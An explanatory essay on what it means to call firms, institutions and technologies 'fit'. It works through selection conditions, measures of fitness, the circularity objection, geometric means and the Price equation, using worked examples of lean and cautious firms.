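# Defining fitness for firms, institutions and technologies

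## What does it mean to call a firm, institution or technology fit?

In evolutionary biology, fitness is an organism's actual or expected success in surviving and reproducing. Economists, sociologists and historians also apply the word to firms, states, legal codes, business methods and machines. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and by 1900 Walter Bagehot, Thorstein Veblen and others had used Darwin's principle of selection to explain why some customs, nations and firms last. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) sketches this history. The best-known modern version is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which treats firms as the units of selection in a market and their routines as something like genes.

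A selection explanation accounts for a change in a population by the unequal success of variants that keep their traits. Suppose the restaurants in a town serve customers faster, on average, than they did ten years ago. The cooks may have learned to work faster. A selection explanation would be that slow restaurants closed and fast ones opened branches, so the average speed rose even though no restaurant changed its pace. Some arguments about artificial intelligence have the same form. They hold that competition will spread whichever AI systems or organisations compete best, including harmful ones.

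Calling the fast restaurants fitter does not imply that they are better. Aldrich and colleagues stress that the outcomes of selection need not be just or optimal, and Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) note in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

### Three conditions, with an industry as the case

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, they survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The corresponding conditions in society are variation, unequal success and persistence of traits. The usual social example is an industry, which is a population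 of competing firms.

Firms vary widely in size, productivity, growth and chance of survival, as *The survival of start-ups in time of crisis* (2019) notes in its review of the economics of industries.

The differences must also last. If every firm reshuffled its methods each month, the failure of the badly run ones in January would not affect how the industry worked in June. Hodgson and Knudsen give the number of layers of management as an example of a trait, meaning a feature that an observer can describe without knowing how well the firm did. When firms with many layers go bankrupt and the others keep their structure, the industry's average number of layers falls. The average would also fall if every firm removed a layer of management. An identity called the Price equation separates the effect of such changes within firms from the effect of bankruptcies.

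Unequal success means that some firms do better than others partly because of the trait. Hodgson and Knudsen always treat selection as a causal claim, and call a bare record of who survived "sorting". In their example, wolverines tend to catch the slow reindeer in a herd, whereas an avalanche may kill fast and slow alike. The same number could survive in both cases, but speed explains which reindeer are left only if wolverines did the killing. Likewise, a list of bankruptcies in an industry could reflect selection for good management, an earthquake, or firms moving abroad.

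Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, points out that Lewontin's conditions specify when selection can occur but are not a model of the process. In particular, they don't determine which outcome counts as success.

### Why success needs a definition

A biologist can often measure a moth's fitness by counting its offspring, but firms have no neat equivalent. A firm can survive for a century without growing, double its sales every year until it collapses, open branches, spin off a new company, or go bankrupt after half its rivals have adopted its methods. Anyone who claims that fitter firms spread has to choose whether to measure fitness by survival, growth, offshoots or imitation, and economists who study selection have made different choices.

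Metcalfe and Ramlogan (2006), in *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change*, treat measured fitness as differential growth, or how much faster one firm grows than another. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, calculate it as a firm's share of the population after selection divided by its share before, and warn that the fittest firm in this sense need not have the lowest costs. *The survival of start-ups in time of crisis* ties fitness to both survival and growth. Hodgson and Knudsen (2013), in *Darwin's Conjecture Blog*, which summarises their book on social evolution, define fitness as the propensity of whatever a firm carries to be copied. They write that it "does not simply mean survival", because if it did, the claim that fitter firms survive would be circular.

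This disagreement is partly about the measure of fitness, the outcome that counts as success, and partly about the bearer of fitness, the thing that is supposed to be fit. Hodgson and Knudsen's definition differs from the others on the bearer, because it attributes fitness to what the firm carries rather than to the firm itself.

### What meets the market and what others copy

A company deals with the market as a single unit. Customers sign contracts with it, banks lend to it, and a bankruptcy ends all of its operations together. Its rivals, however, rarely copy the whole company. They copy its routines, which are regular ways of doing things in an organisation that persist and that others can reproduce, such as an accounting convention or a management procedure. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, base their account of economic selection on this difference. They insist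 that a routine is a capacity and not the behaviour itself, so a firm whose staff work only on weekdays still has its routines on Sunday. Routines spread when employees change jobs, when consultants bring know-how from one client to another, or when management builds a second plant modelled on the first.

The philosophical terms for the two roles are interactor and replicator. An interactor, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* takes from David Hull, is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in such a way that replication is differential. A replicator is the thing that gets copied. Hodgson and Knudsen set four tests that an interactor must pass:

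- If it perishes, the replicators it carries will very probably perish too.
- Those replicators are parts of its structure and deal with the outside world through it.
- It and the things outside it can, in all likelihood, outlive one another.
- Its properties determine how many successors its replicators can expect.

A firm passes the tests because its routines usually disappear when it does, and its performance affects how widely they spread. Other firms copy the routines of more profitable firms, and profitable firms copy their own as they expand. An employee's personal habits are not among the firm's replicators, since she takes them to her next job. A production team within the firm generally fails the tests because it dissolves when the firm does.

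Takeovers are hard to classify under this scheme. Hodgson and Knudsen favour counting an absorbed firm as a survivor, because its teams and routines may continue inside the buyer, and a bankrupt firm as dead. Yet they also report that teams and routines seldom come through a merger intact. A firm can therefore count as a survivor after losing most of its teams and routines, so an analyst who counts surviving firms and one who counts surviving routines may disagree about the same merger.

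A routine can also prosper while the firms that first used it shrink or vanish, and this case matters more for the spread of practices. Hodgson and Knudsen use "diffusion" to mean the copying of routines without the copying of firms, and consider it common for ideas and technologies. In *The business model as a generative replicator*, Brette and Chassagnon (2021) extend the idea of a replicator to whole business models.

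The same distinction applies to institutions and technologies. The Roman state is gone, but much of its private law survives in the codes of other states. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, and other manufacturers copied the design until it dominated the market, but IBM sold its own PC business to Lenovo in 2005. Whether the IBM PC was fit depends on whether we are judging the design or IBM's business in it.

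### Five measures

Once the bearer of fitness is clear, five outcomes are commonly used to measure its fitness. Survival is whether the bearer still exists at the end of a stated period. Growth is the rate at which its size, usually measured in sales or staff, changes over the period. Profit is its revenue minus its costs, expressed as a sum of money or a percentage of sales. Market share is its portion of all sales in a market at a given date. Imitation by others is the number of outsiders that adopt its routines or design.

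The measures belong partly to different kinds of selection. Survival is the only one that matters in subset selection, where a population changes only because some of its members disappear, as in a wave of bankruptcies. Imitation belongs to successor selection, in which some members leave more copies or descendants than others. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that subset selection uses up variety and eventually stops, while imperfect copying keeps supplying new variants. Growth doesn't fit well in either category, because a firm that triples its sales has neither removed a rival nor left a descendant, though it now applies its methods to three times as much business.

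A quality that produces success on one measure may not produce it on another. Metcalfe and Ramlogan note that the conditions that drive firms out of an industry differ from those that make the remaining firms grow at unequal rates, although both involve profitability. Holm and colleagues describe one way that growth and profit can diverge. Firms compete for workers as well as customers, so a growing firm may have to offer higher wages, which raises its costs.

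### An industry of 200 firms

A hypothetical industry shows how far the measures can diverge. It starts with 100 lean firms, which keep little cash, and 100 cautious firms, which hold reserves. Each firm has sales of 1. After ten years, 40 of the original lean firms survive, with sales of 4 each and a profit margin of 2%, while 80 of the cautious firms survive, with sales of 1.5 each and a margin of 8%. Meanwhile, 60 new firms have entered the industry and copied the lean model, and none has copied the cautious one. The table gives sales and profit for the original firms only.

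| Measure, after ten years | Lean | Cautious | Cautious share of total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (original firms still alive) | 40 | 80 | 67% | Cautious |
| Growth (sales per surviving firm, start = 1) | 4 | 1.5 | n/a | Lean |
| Market share (sales of original firms) | 160 | 120 | 43% | Lean |
| Profit (of original firms) | 3.2 | 9.6 | 75% | Cautious |
| Imitation (all firms using the model, copies included) | 100 | 80 | 44% | Lean |

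An economist who studies bankruptcies would report that cautious firms did better, since they were twice as likely to last the decade. An investor who looked at total profit would agree, but a colleague who looked at sales would report that cautious firms did worse. All three would be correct, because each used a different measure of success.

The growth figure also depends on which firms are counted. Among survivors, lean firms quadrupled their sales and cautious firms increased theirs by 50%. Averaged over all the firms that started, with failed firms counted as zero, sales rose by 60% for the lean group and 20% for the cautious group. Lean firms still grew more, but the gap is much smaller than among survivors alone.

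The comparison changes again if we assign fitness to the practice rather than the firm. Sixty lean firms died, but 60 newcomers adopted the lean model, so it has as many users as it had at the start. The cautious model lost only 20 firms but has a fifth fewer users. Counting the newcomers also lowers the cautious model's share of industry sales, from 43% among the original firms to 35% if each newcomer has sales of 1.

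The choice of period also matters. Suppose the original firms, not counting the copies, keep dying and growing at the same rates for fifty years, with unchanged margins. The expected result is about one surviving lean firm, with sales of roughly 1,000, and 33 cautious firms with combined sales of about 250. The cautious firms are now far ahead on survival but no longer lead on profit, because the one lean firm earns slightly more than all 33 combined. If the firms fail independently of one another, however, there is a better than one-in-three chance that no lean firm survives. A bearer's realised fitness, the success it actually had, can therefore differ greatly from its expected fitness, the success that its traits and surroundings disposed it to have.

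So the question "which type was fitter?" has no answer until someone states the bearer of fitness, the measure and the period. Once these are stated, the rival verdicts on this industry are compatible. Over ten years, the cautious firms were fitter in survival and profit, the lean firms in sales growth, and the lean model was fitter in the number of firms that used it.

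## Is it circular to say that the fittest survive?

In the invented industry of 200 firms, 80 cautious firms lasted ten years, against 40 lean ones. An economist might explain this by saying that the cautious firms were fitter. But if she means by "fitter" only that more of them survived, she has explained their survival by their survival. Critics of Darwin have pressed this objection for about 150 years, and it threatens selection explanations in economics and history too. Applied to firms, the argument is:

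1. According to the selection explanation, some firms survived because they were fitter than their rivals.
2. To be fitter than one's rivals is to survive when they do not.
3. So, according to the explanation, some firms survived because they survived.
4. No fact explains itself.
5. So the selection explanation explains nothing.

A related complaint is that "the fittest firms survive" cannot be tested if it is a tautology, which is a statement that is true because of the meaning of its words, such as "all widows have been married". No observation can refute a tautology, so no pattern of bankruptcies could count against the claim, and therefore none could count in its favour.

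The argument works only if the same outcome both defines fitness and is the thing to be explained. Metcalfe and Ramlogan measure fitness by growth, so "fitter firms grow faster" is true by definition, but "fitter firms survive longer" could be false, because fast-growing firms might go bankrupt more often. Replacing survival with another measure therefore doesn't remove the circularity if the economist then tries to explain success on that measure. She can instead reject premise 2 and define fitness as something that exists before survival and helps to produce it, or give up premise 1 and use particular traits as the explanation.

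### History of the charge

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was already defending it in 1873 against critics who called it a "mere truism", as the philosopher John Wilkins notes in *tautology 1a* (2009). In *Fitness*, Ramsey and Pence find this criticism in an 1879 book by the novelist Samuel Butler and add that creationists still use it.

Biologists later made the charge of circularity easier to bring by defining fitness as reproductive success. A 1958 genetics textbook by Edmund Sinnott, L. C. Dunn and Theodosius Dobzhansky equated the fittest with whoever has the most children and grandchildren. In *The tautology problem* (2009), Wilkins reads this as a politically motivated attempt to stop propagandists from treating "fit" as a term of praise. In 1959, Michael Lerner wrote that if fitness is the number of surviving offspring, then anyone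 who explains evolution by saying that the fittest have the most offspring is arguing in a circle.

The charge of circularity reached a wide public in the 1970s. Wilkins's *Tautology 3* (2009) traces it from a 1971 book by the lawyer Norman Macbeth to a 1976 article in *Harper's Magazine* by the journalist Tom Bethell. In 1974, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws. In 1978 he said he had changed his mind, but Elgin and Sober argue in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) that his view stayed the same in substance.

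### The same circle in social science

Suppose a business writer says that a retailer outlasted its competitors because it was more adaptable, and her only evidence that it was more adaptable is that it is still trading and they are not. She is using "adaptable" to mean "survived", and would have called the retailer rigid if it had failed.

Theories of cultural evolution, which apply selection to ideas and customs, face the same difficulty. *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* (Ramsey and De Block, 2015) quotes the biologist David Sloan Wilson on memes, the units of culture that are supposed to spread by copying. Wilson demanded in 1999 that theorists define cultural fitness independently of what evolves. He wrote that "we have achieved no insight" if our only reason for calling the opening four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme is that they are common.

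Some definitions of cultural fitness risk this circularity. Ramsey and De Block list one that defines it as a cultural variant's ability to be copied, stored and reproduced more often than other variants. The definition isn't strictly circular, because having an ability is different from exercising it. But a theorist who can detect the ability only by counting copies has no more evidence than Wilson's imagined theorist. Ramsey and De Block also report a complaint by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths endorsed, that nobody has explained what the fitness of ideas consists in or, usually, why some ideas are fitter than others. A biologist, by contrast, can point to wing colour to explain why some moths are fitter than others.

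### Fitness as a propensity

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins who were equally fit but had different numbers of children. In the usual telling, lightning kills one twin before he has children, and the other raises a family. If fitness is the number of offspring, the second twin was much fitter, although the two did not differ in any trait that mattered. Most people would rather say that they were equally fit and one was unlucky. The same goes for two bakeries with the same recipes, staff and savings if lightning burns one down.

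Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, built on this intuition. They defined an organism's fitness as its propensity to leave offspring, meaning how strongly it is disposed to do so, regardless of how many it actually leaves. Ramsey and Pence compare this with solubility. A grain of salt that never leaves the shaker is still soluble, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it into water.

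A propensity can also be expressed as a number. In *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, Grant Ramsey gives the example of a wildebeest with a 0.3 probability of leaving no offspring, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three. Multiplying each number of offspring by its probability and adding the results gives 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4. This average over the possible outcomes, which need not be a whole number, was Brandon's original measure of fitness.

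Premise 2 of the circularity argument is false on this definition, because fitness now means expected fitness, and survival or reproduction is its probable effect. "The cautious firms survived because they were disposed to survive" has the same form as "the salt dissolved because it was soluble". The fitter of two firms can also fail first by chance, which the old definition ruled out. Chance matters most when numbers are small. Three tosses of a fair coin can easily all come up heads, and three firms of the fitter type can easily all go bankrupt, but the results for 300 tosses or 300 firms will seldom be so far from the odds. Hodgson and Knudsen's definition of fitness as a propensity to be copied is of the same kind.

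We may not need to settle whether the twins were equally fit. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that the theory of natural selection is fundamentally about the fitness of traits, so it doesn't imply that any two particular individuals are equally or unequally fit. For the bakeries, the question is then whether those with sprinklers last longer than those without. An economist can investigate that with a few hundred bakeries but would learn almost nothing from two.

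Kenneth Waters argued in 1986 that defining fitness as a propensity still leaves the principle that the fittest survive either tautological or untestable. Roughly, his argument is that the principle becomes "if one firm is fitter than another, it will probably last longer", which is true by definition if "fitter" means "likely to last longer". The principle could instead connect chances with actual survival rates, so that about nine in ten firms with a 90% chance of surviving the year will survive it. But that is a general rule of probability, and bankruptcies cannot refute it, because any run of failures might have been bad luck.

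The dilemma seems right to me about the principle, but its consequences are limited. Waters thought biologists can say that some organisms are fitter than others, and infer that the fitter ones will probably reproduce more, without turning the inference into a special law. He did not conclude that Darwin's theory is empty.

The propensity view needs some account of where the propensity comes from. Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Their explanation has some content, since it locates the cause in the opium, but a patient would learn very little from it. In *Probability in Biology*, Millstein (2016) defends the propensity view against the charge of circularity and describes fitness as a probabilistic ability based on heritable physical traits. An economist who adopted a similar definition would have to say which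 features of the cautious firms gave them their better odds.

### Fitness as problem-solving

Economists also have a practical reason to want such an account. Suppose equal numbers of franchised and independent cafés open each year. In the past, seven franchises have survived their first year for every three independents, and an economist infers that their fitness stands in the same ratio. This year the survivors split evenly. Franchises may be fitter and have had a bad year, or they may never have been fitter and the earlier ratio was luck. Older counts won't settle the question, since they may also reflect luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* uses a biological case with the same numbers to argue that biologists need some way to assess fitness other than counting offspring.

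In 2004, Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg offered a definition of fitness that doesn't depend on how many offspring an organism has. One organism is fitter than another in a given environment if its traits solve the "design problems" of that environment more fully. A cold climate presents the problem of keeping warm, and thick fur solves it better than thin fur, whether or not the furrier animal has more young. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had answered Bethell along these lines in *Darwin's Untimely Burial* (1976). He wrote that certain traits are superior "by an engineer's criterion" before anyone sees whether they spread. His example was the woolly mammoth, whose climate turned cold before it evolved a shaggy coat.

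The definition is hard to apply when there is more than one problem to solve. Every feature of the surroundings that affects survival presents a problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the number of such problems as probably uncountable. There is also no common unit for comparing solutions to different problems. If one restaurant serves customers quickly but pays a high rent, and another is slow but cheap to run, it is unclear which solves the problems of the restaurant trade more fully. The economist could weight each problem by how much it affects survival. But if she takes the weights from the list of restaurants that survived, and then uses her score to explain why those restaurants survived, her explanation is circular.

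This objection rules out problem-solving as a general definition of fitness, but it does not rule out narrower comparisons. An observer can measure how well a moth's wings match tree bark without counting how many moths birds have eaten. It is also possible to measure how many weeks a restaurant could pay its staff without customers. Neither measurement gives the overall fitness of the moth or the restaurant, but each gives an independent reason to expect it to last.

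### Conceding the truism

The remaining reply is to accept that "the fittest survive" is a truism and look for the theory's empirical content elsewhere. Wallace, who had defended natural selection for decades, wrote in 1913 that it is "a mere truism that the fittest survive". He found the theory's substance in its claims about storms, droughts and cold, and about which animals are better adapted to withstand them.

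Even Robert Peters, who argued in *The American Naturalist* that the general theory is tautological, allowed in 1978 that specific theories may be predictive when they define fitness independently. His example, which a reader of *Tautology 3* quotes, defined fitness as the capacity to burrow. If burrowing animals die as often as the others, that specific theory is wrong, but the general principle is unaffected. Peters regarded this as a defect in the principle, but one can equally say that the principle supplies the form of an explanation and observation has to supply the rest.

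Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, reaches a similar view by treating fitness as a propensity to spread. He argues that the principle is not a tautology, because an existing propensity to spread can explain actual spread. But he adds that the principle isn't much use until we know what raises fitness in a particular setting.

Bagg's wider argument raises the most serious difficulty for this reply. Biologists who want to know what a trait is for can start from a short list of functions, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. Social scientists already look for the local causes that lead people to adopt some practices and not others. If a selection explanation consists entirely of claims about local causes, talk of fitness may add little to what a historian would have done anyway. Bagg expects that, in the vast majority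 of cases, social scientists who took the parallel with biology seriously would go on doing what they were already doing.

The philosopher Roberta Millstein once defined selection without the word "fitness", as a process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to differences in their reproductive success. Ramsey and De Block reply that this definition keeps the concept, because anyone who wants to know how strongly a difference affects success still has to measure its influence, and a fitness value provides that measurement. Their answer seems right, and it also shows that fitness has a modest role. For firms, fitness summarises how well a type can be expected to do, while the type's traits and surroundings explain why.

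Combining the replies therefore works best for social claims. Fitness means expected success on a stated measure, so "the fittest probably succeed" is a truism, but "firms with large cash reserves are more likely to survive a recession" is a claim about the world.

### Why an average is not enough

The obvious way to calculate expected success, averaging the possible outcomes, can give the wrong winner. Suppose one firm's sales grow by exactly 10% every year. Another firm's sales are multiplied each year by either 1.6 or 0.6, with equal odds. The average of 1.6 and 0.6 is 1.1, so both firms have an expected growth of 10% a year.

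But a good year followed by a bad one multiplies the risky firm's sales by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, a loss of 4% over two years in which the steady firm gains 21%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is the sum of the yearly multipliers divided by their number. The geometric mean of two multipliers is the square root of their product, here the square root of 0.96, or about 0.98. When growth compounds, the geometric mean gives the typical rate in the long run, which for the risky firm is a decline of about 2% a year.

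| Starting sales = 1 | Steady firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of yearly multipliers | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Geometric mean of yearly multipliers | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Expected sales after 20 years | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Median sales after 20 years | 6.7 | 0.66 |
| Median sales after 100 years | 13,781 | 0.13 |

The risky firm's expected sales match the steady firm's only because of a few very lucky outcomes. It has a 13% chance of being ahead of the steady firm after 20 years, and those cases supply about 85% of its expected sales. Its chance of being larger than when it started is 41% after 20 years and 31% after 100. That chance approaches zero over time, so the firm almost surely shrinks eventually, but this can take much longer than most firms exist.

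Biologists met this problem in the 1970s through the work of John Gillespie. In an example that philosophers often use, every member of one type has two offspring, while every member of another has either one or three, depending on the year. Both types have an arithmetic mean of two offspring. Ramsey calculates that after ten generations of alternating good and bad years, a single founder of the steady type has 1,024 descendants and a single founder of the variable type has 243.

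Working within the propensity view, Brandon decided in 1990 that variability itself lowers fitness, so he subtracted a correction for it from the expected number of offspring. He could not give a single formula for the correction because its form depends on the details of each case. Ramsey thinks Brandon was mistaken, and that the fault lies in comparing arithmetic means when growth multiplies. For any average x and any swing y, a good and a bad year together give (x + y)(x − y) = x² − y², which is always less than the x² of two steady years. With x = 1.1 and y = 0.5, that is 1.21 − 0.25 = 0.96. But if the variable type has one or four offspring, its geometric mean is two, so it keeps pace with a steady type that always has two, although it varies even more.

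On either view the steady firm is fitter for long-run growth, and I find Ramsey's description simpler for this example because it needs no correction. The geometric mean is the right guide when all of a firm's business shares the same luck. But if a holding company owned a thousand such risky businesses, each with independent luck, and divided their money equally among them every year, it would grow by close to 10% annually. The good and bad results would largely cancel out within each year, so the arithmetic mean would be the right guide.

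Charles Pence and Ramsey proposed a more general measure in 2013, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They take the logarithm of the number of descendants, average it over all possible futures, weighted by probability, and divide by the time elapsed. They then find the limit of the result as time increases indefinitely, and take its exponential to undo the logarithm. Applied to sales, this method gives a fitness of 1.10 for the steady firm and 0.98 for the risky one. It gives zero to any lineage that is certain to die out eventually, which makes it awkward for firms, since a company with even a 1% chance of closing for good each year is certain to close eventually. For comparing such firms, it is better to state a period, such as ten years.

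The choice of average can also make the claim circular. An analyst who sees which firm won and then picks the mean that ranks it first has again defined fitness by the outcome. She can avoid this by choosing the mean before she looks at the results, based on what she knows about how the firms grow.

### A test for claims about firms

Whether a social claim is circular depends on three questions. Did someone describe the trait before knowing who succeeded? Did they measure it separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain? And could it have failed to predict that outcome?

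The economist George Stigler introduced the survivor technique in *The Economies of Scale* (1958) to find the most efficient size of firm or plant in an industry without estimating anyone's costs. As *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) describes it, the technique sorts an industry into size classes at two dates and treats the classes whose market share has grown as the efficient ones. This is harmless as a way of describing an industry. The economic historian Jeremy Atack points out that the technique provides only descriptive estimates, which may indicate that economies of scale exist but not how large they are.

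Suppose someone uses the result as an explanation and says that medium-sized plants gained market share because they were the efficient size. Size itself passes the test, since anyone could have recorded it at the first date. But the explanation relies on efficiency, and nobody knew which size was efficient until the second date, because the only measure of efficiency was the gain in market share. If small plants had gained instead, they would have counted as efficient by the same method. The explanation therefore fails on all three counts. It also hides other possible causes, such as a tax break for medium-sized plants. An economist could repair it by measuring each plant's cost per unit of output at the first date and then checking whether the low-cost plants gained share.

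It is not circular to claim that restaurants are more likely to be trading after five years if they open with at least three months' rent in the bank. A researcher can define the trait before any restaurant opens, measure it from bank statements on opening day, and later count closures from a separate register. The claim could also be false, if well-funded owners expanded recklessly or if location mattered so much that savings made no difference.

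Economists do studies of this kind, though the trait they study may belong to a firm's surroundings rather than the firm itself. In *New-Firm Survival and the Technological Regime*, Audretsch compared the ten-year survival of more than 11,000 manufacturing firms founded in 1976. He tested whether survival rates differed between industries because of features such as economies of scale and capital intensity (roughly, how much machinery and other capital production requires). Economists can measure both features without knowing which firms failed, and either might have turned out to be unrelated to survival.

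The restaurant claim can pass the test and still be false. Even if it is true, the savings may not be what keeps restaurants open, since people who save before opening may also be better managers. The researcher also has to measure savings at the right time. If she used each restaurant's last available bank statement instead of the one from opening day, low balances would predict closure extremely well, but many of them would be low because the restaurant was already failing.

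## What does the mathematics of selection say about fitness?

If a researcher records a trait without looking at who succeeded, as with the restaurants' savings on opening day, she can calculate how much unequal success changed the trait's average in the population. The geneticist George Price published a general formula for this in 1970, and economists have since applied it to firms. The formula requires a census of the population before selection, another after it, and a record of which later members derive from which earlier ones.

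### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the formula in a few lines. Give each firm a number i, and write Σ for a sum over all firms. The symbols are:

- qᵢ is the firm's share of the population at the start, which is 1/200 if 200 firms count equally.
- zᵢ is the value of its trait, and Z = Σ qᵢzᵢ is the average trait.
- wᵢ is its fitness on whatever measure the researcher has chosen, and W = Σ qᵢwᵢ is average fitness.
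- q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/W is the share of the later population that derives from firm i.
- z′ᵢ is the trait value of whatever derives from firm i, which is usually the same firm some years later.

The change in the average trait is the later average minus the earlier one:

Z′ − Z = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Subtracting Σ q′ᵢzᵢ and adding it back changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the right-hand side:

Z′ − Z = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

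The sum that contains q′ᵢ − qᵢ is the selection term. It is the change that would have occurred if every firm had kept its trait and only the shares had moved. The other sum is the within-firm term, which is zero if no firm changed its trait. Putting qᵢwᵢ/W in place of q′ᵢ gives the usual form of the Price equation:

Z′ − Z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wΔz)/W

Here Δz is the change in a firm's own trait, and E is an average over the starting population. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when firms with high values of the trait tend to have high fitness.

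### Selection for and against caution

In the industry of 100 cautious and 100 lean firms, each cautious firm has a value of 1 for the trait "cautious" and each lean firm has a value of 0. The average trait value is then the proportion of cautious firms, which starts at 0.5. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes this method for populations of two types.

If fitness is survival, each firm has a fitness of 1 if it lasted the ten years and 0 if it did not. Cautious firms average 0.8 and lean firms 0.4, so mean fitness W is 0.6. The product of fitness and trait is 1 for the 80 surviving cautious firms and 0 for all other firms, so it averages 80/200 = 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the selection term is 0.1/0.6 = +0.167. This matches the rise in the cautious firms' share, from half of the original firms to two-thirds of the survivors.

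Now let fitness be a firm's final sales divided by its starting sales of 1, with failed firms counted as zero. Cautious firms average 1.2 and lean firms 1.6, so mean fitness W is 1.4. The covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the selection term is −0.1/1.4 = −0.071. Selection over the same ten years therefore favors caution among firms but works against it among units of sales.

| Measure used as fitness | Cautious average | Lean average | W | Covariance | Selection term |
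|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.167 |
| Final sales | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.071 |
| Users of the model, copies included | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.056 |
| Final profit | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.064 | +0.016 | +0.250 |

The row for users treats each newcomer as a descendant of the lean firm it copied. If a newcomer took its methods from three firms, a third of the newcomer could count towards each under Frank's definitions. A researcher who thought the newcomers had worked out the lean model for themselves would have to leave them out of the selection term and record them as entrants.

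The within-firm term is zero in every row because no firm changed type. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 surviving lean firms had built up reserves and become cautious. With fitness measured by survival, the selection term would still be +0.167, because the same firms died. The within-firm term would be (20/200)/0.6, which is also +0.167, and the proportion of cautious firms would rise from 50% to 83.3%. Someone who saw only those two proportions could not tell that selection had caused half of the rise.

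### An identity that fits every measure

The derivation holds whatever w stands for, provided the weights are not negative and have a positive average. Even the number of letters in each firm's name would work. If cautious firms' names averaged 12 letters and lean firms' names 8, cautious firms would have 60% of the letters and the selection term would be +0.1. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer sales to survival, or either of them to name length, as a measure of fitness. It does rule out using profit when a firm loses money, because that firm's weight would be negative and could not represent a share of the total.

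The Price equation is thus an identity, true of any two censuses linked in the required way, and critics have faulted it for this. Frank reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed it as the equivalent of a tautology, and that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you must always score one goal more than your opponent. Frank had called it a mathematical tautology himself, but he meant that it expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways, as 1729 can also be written 12³ + 1. Rewriting a quantity can be useful. In the example above, it separated the deaths of lean firms from their conversion, though it can't explain why those firms died.

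An application becomes empirical when the fitness values are not calculated from the outcome they are meant to explain. Frank notes that a researcher can either assume fitnesses and calculate the later population, or observe both populations and calculate the fitnesses. With the second method, the equation will fit perfectly whatever happened. To make a testable prediction, she could apply the first decade's survival rates, 80% for cautious firms and 40% for lean ones, to the second decade. Of the 120 surviving firms, she would then expect 64 cautious and 16 lean ones to remain, making cautious firms 80% of the survivors. That prediction could fail, for instance if the first decade contained a recession and the second did not.

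*Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that the Price equation alone is not enough to follow an average trait through time. Doing so also requires knowing how the covariance between the trait and fitness changes, which depends on further statistics of the population that the equation doesn't supply.

A successful prediction would still not establish the cause, as was the case with the restaurants' savings. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that a trait and fitness can covary because the trait causes fitness, because fitness causes the trait, or because something else causes both.

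A researcher who studies growth still has to choose which quantity's growth to measure. Metcalfe and Ramlogan show that the same productivity data give different selection effects when economists weight firms by output and by employment. Suppose two firms each keep 100 workers, and one raises its output from 200 units to 300 while the other stays at 100. If we weight by employment, selection contributes nothing, because neither firm's share of workers has changed, and the whole rise in output per worker took place inside the first firm. But the first firm's share of output rose from two thirds to three quarters, so if we weight by output and track the labour needed per unit, selection accounts for a quarter of the fall in labour per unit.

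The choice of accounting method can reverse a conclusion about where an economy's productivity growth comes from. Metcalfe and Ramlogan describe work by Baldwin and Gu on Canadian factories, in which changes within plants explained roughly 27% to 30% of productivity growth between 1979 and 1999. When Baldwin and Gu applied another method to the same data, the figure was about 70%.

### Growth as fitness

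Evolutionary economists who follow Stanley Metcalfe mostly use growth relative to the industry average. The reason lies in the arithmetic of market shares. Let yᵢ be a firm's output and Y the output of the industry, so that the firm's market share is sᵢ = yᵢ/Y. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. If gᵢ is the firm's growth rate and G is the industry's, which equals the average of the firms' growth rates weighted by market share, then

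rate of change of sᵢ = sᵢ(gᵢ − G)

In the replicator equation, a firm's market share rises when it grows faster than its industry and falls when it grows more slowly. Market share is a poor guide to fitness in this sense because it reflects all of a firm's past growth. A company with 60% of a market is unfit if it grows by 2% a year while the industry grows by 5%, and it loses 1.8 percentage points of the market a year. A newcomer with 1% that outgrows the industry by 20 percentage points is very fit, though at first it gains only 0.2 points a year.

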